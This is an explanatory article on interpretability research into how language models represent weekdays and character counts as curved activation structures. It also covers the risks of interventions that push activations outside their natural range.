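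The remaining 0.2% did shift the days in the directions that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early times moving a day towards the previous one and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, equivalent to about three hours, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases about weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size, so a small rotation isn't specific to time, even if its direction is systematic.

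To find out whether the model uses these shifts, the researchers gave it sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways to write a clock time and calculated the average predicted hour on a 24-hour circle. Then they altered the activation at "Wednesday" in one of three ways, always by the same distance:

| Edit | Change in the predicted hour |
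| --- | --- |
| Up to halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | −1.8 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | +1.1 hours |
| In a random direction off the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |

If the ring carried the time, moving halfway to the next day would represent a change of twelve hours, but the actual effect was about one minute. The off-ring edits used the difference between activations for late and early times, with the part along the ring removed. These edits worked, so the small effect along the ring can't be due to the prompt, the token or the size of the edit. The model uses information about the time at the weekday's token, but it doesn't get that information from the position on the ring.

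### Doubt between two days

A position between Monday and Tuesday could also represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels ranging from "always" for one day and "never" for the other to "sometimes" for both. They read the activation after layer 28 at the final full stop, because the activation at the first weekday's token can't reflect the second day, which comes later.

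As the sentence became more evenly balanced, activations moved towards the centre of the ring. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, and across all separations it fell by 21% to 27%. The angle to the nearest day hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day instead, and they moved outwards again as the stated confidence increased.

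The activations formed two groups, one near the direction of each candidate day. An even blend of Monday and Wednesday would instead have pointed towards Tuesday, which lies between them. The researchers analysed the groups separately because averaging them would have given a midpoint that was close to hardly any individual sentence's activation. They saw the same pattern when they expressed the doubt with percentages, odds or other adverbs.

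The evidence is less clear for neighbouring days, which matter most for determining what lies in a single gap, because the two groups are too close together to separate cleanly. Activations were about 0.2 days from the nearest day at both low and high uncertainty, so uncertainty doesn't push them further into the gaps. The two separate groups are better evidence than this distance that activations stay near the days, because points spread evenly around the ring would be only 0.25 days from the nearest day on average.

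### Weekdays in ordinary text

Researchers can guess only a few meanings for the gaps between points, so Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary web text. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and recorded Llama's activation at the last token after layer 28. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the rest to see where activations fall in that plane.

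Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the gaps appeared to be occupied. A context could cause this scatter by rotating the day around the ring or by shifting all seven days equally in the same direction. Such a shift would not be evidence about positions within the week.

To separate the two, the researchers replaced the final weekday in every excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with identical preceding text for each excerpt. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each one. This removes any shift that all seven days share but would preserve a rotation around the ring's centre.

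After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The days also kept nearly the same orientation from one excerpt to the next. The ring had therefore seemed filled in mostly because the whole ring moved. Some rare kind of text might still rotate the days, but ordinary contexts don't do so systematically.

Together, these tests favour seven states arranged in a circle rather than one continuous variable. The order of the days in the plane is still real and could influence how the model generalises from one day to the next, but it is risky to assume that a position has a meaning just because the spline passes through it.

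### Edits that leave the normal range

A problem with interventions is that they can move an activation outside the distribution that the model produces on its own, for example to a point halfway between two days. Grant and colleagues call such an activation "divergent."

Interventions on a circle can easily cause divergence by accident. On the circle of months, December is at (1, 0) and March is at (0, 1). If researchers keep the cosine of December and copy the sine of March, the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as far from the centre as any month. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates between every pair of points must produce some points outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. Copying both coordinates from March avoids the problem within the plane, but the rest of the activation may still hold traces of December.

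They also found divergence in practice with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching subspaces found by Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

Divergence does no harm if the later layers give the same output with or without it and the researchers are making a claim only about the output. It is harmful if it produces the expected answer through components that are normally inactive, much like the silent pathways that DAS can find. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It classifies an activation as A if any of three ReLU neurons is active, and otherwise as B. These are the only natural activations:

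| Class | First example | Second example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

To turn B into A, we can add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B example becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. But the only neuron active after the edit is inactive for all four natural activations, so the edit's success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

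One remedy is to move the altered activation to the nearest blend of natural ones. In this example that blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). None of the three neurons responds to it, so the edit no longer works, which shows that its earlier success was false. However, a blend of natural activations may not itself be natural. This one lies exactly halfway between two genuine A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A. For weekdays, the blends of the seven averages include the centre of the ring and the straight line between any two days.

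Grant and colleagues propose a different remedy for DAS, a counterfactual latent loss. During training, it penalises the distance between patched activations and natural activations with the same values. For example, if a patch should produce Thursday with an offset of two, the target is the average activation from real prompts with that day and offset. On a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, the loss cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned subspaces worked better on classes absent from training.

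The penalty reduces the risk of false successes but can't eliminate it, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which divergences matter. A more basic limitation is that the penalty needs natural activations as targets, and researchers are trying to find out whether any exist for positions between weekdays.

They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal distribution and testing the same edit in many contexts. In an extended version of their small network, one edit has the intended effect in some contexts but produces a third class, C, in others. No finite set of contexts can rule out such failures.

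This advice applies to the edits that enlarged number circles by factors of 10 and 19. Gupta and colleagues' map of Llama's weekday ring ends at 1.6 times the normal radius. The spokes of low sensitivity continue beyond the ring, which suggests that a modest enlargement is fairly safe for weekdays. The map doesn't show whether a tenfold enlargement is safe, or whether number circles at another token and layer can be safely enlarged.

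### Quantities with many natural values

Continuity is hard to test with weekdays because text names only seven of them. The character-count curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* has far more natural values. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track the number of characters since the last line break and compare it with the width of earlier lines.

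The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The researchers had measured a point for every count, so they didn't need a spline to estimate the curve between distant points.

The steps between neighbouring counts are also small compared with the model's imprecision. Probes trained to read the count had a typical error of five characters, so activations for 42 and 43 must overlap heavily. In the weekday plane, the scatter that remained after subtracting context was only about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to indicate that character-count activations fill the space along their curve while weekday activations leave gaps.

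Interventions gave a matching result. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the limit of 50. The researchers edited the last two tokens in three early layers, subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for another count, and repeated this over a range of counts. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing that part instead hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token should have been a line break. Each inserted average came from real text with that count, so the sweep used no invented values.

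Wurgaft and colleagues include a naturally continuous quantity, the position of a car in a simulated valley. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame. Steering its activations along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred frames and then a jump. These frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between activation distances and output distances, because the researchers calculated the "output" from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position. The two sets of distances were therefore related from the start.

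Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they suggest testing colour next. Months would also be informative, because dates such as 3 August and 30 August give a model many natural positions between July and September. Asking about the weather or the length of the day on such dates could reveal whether the model uses these intermediate positions.
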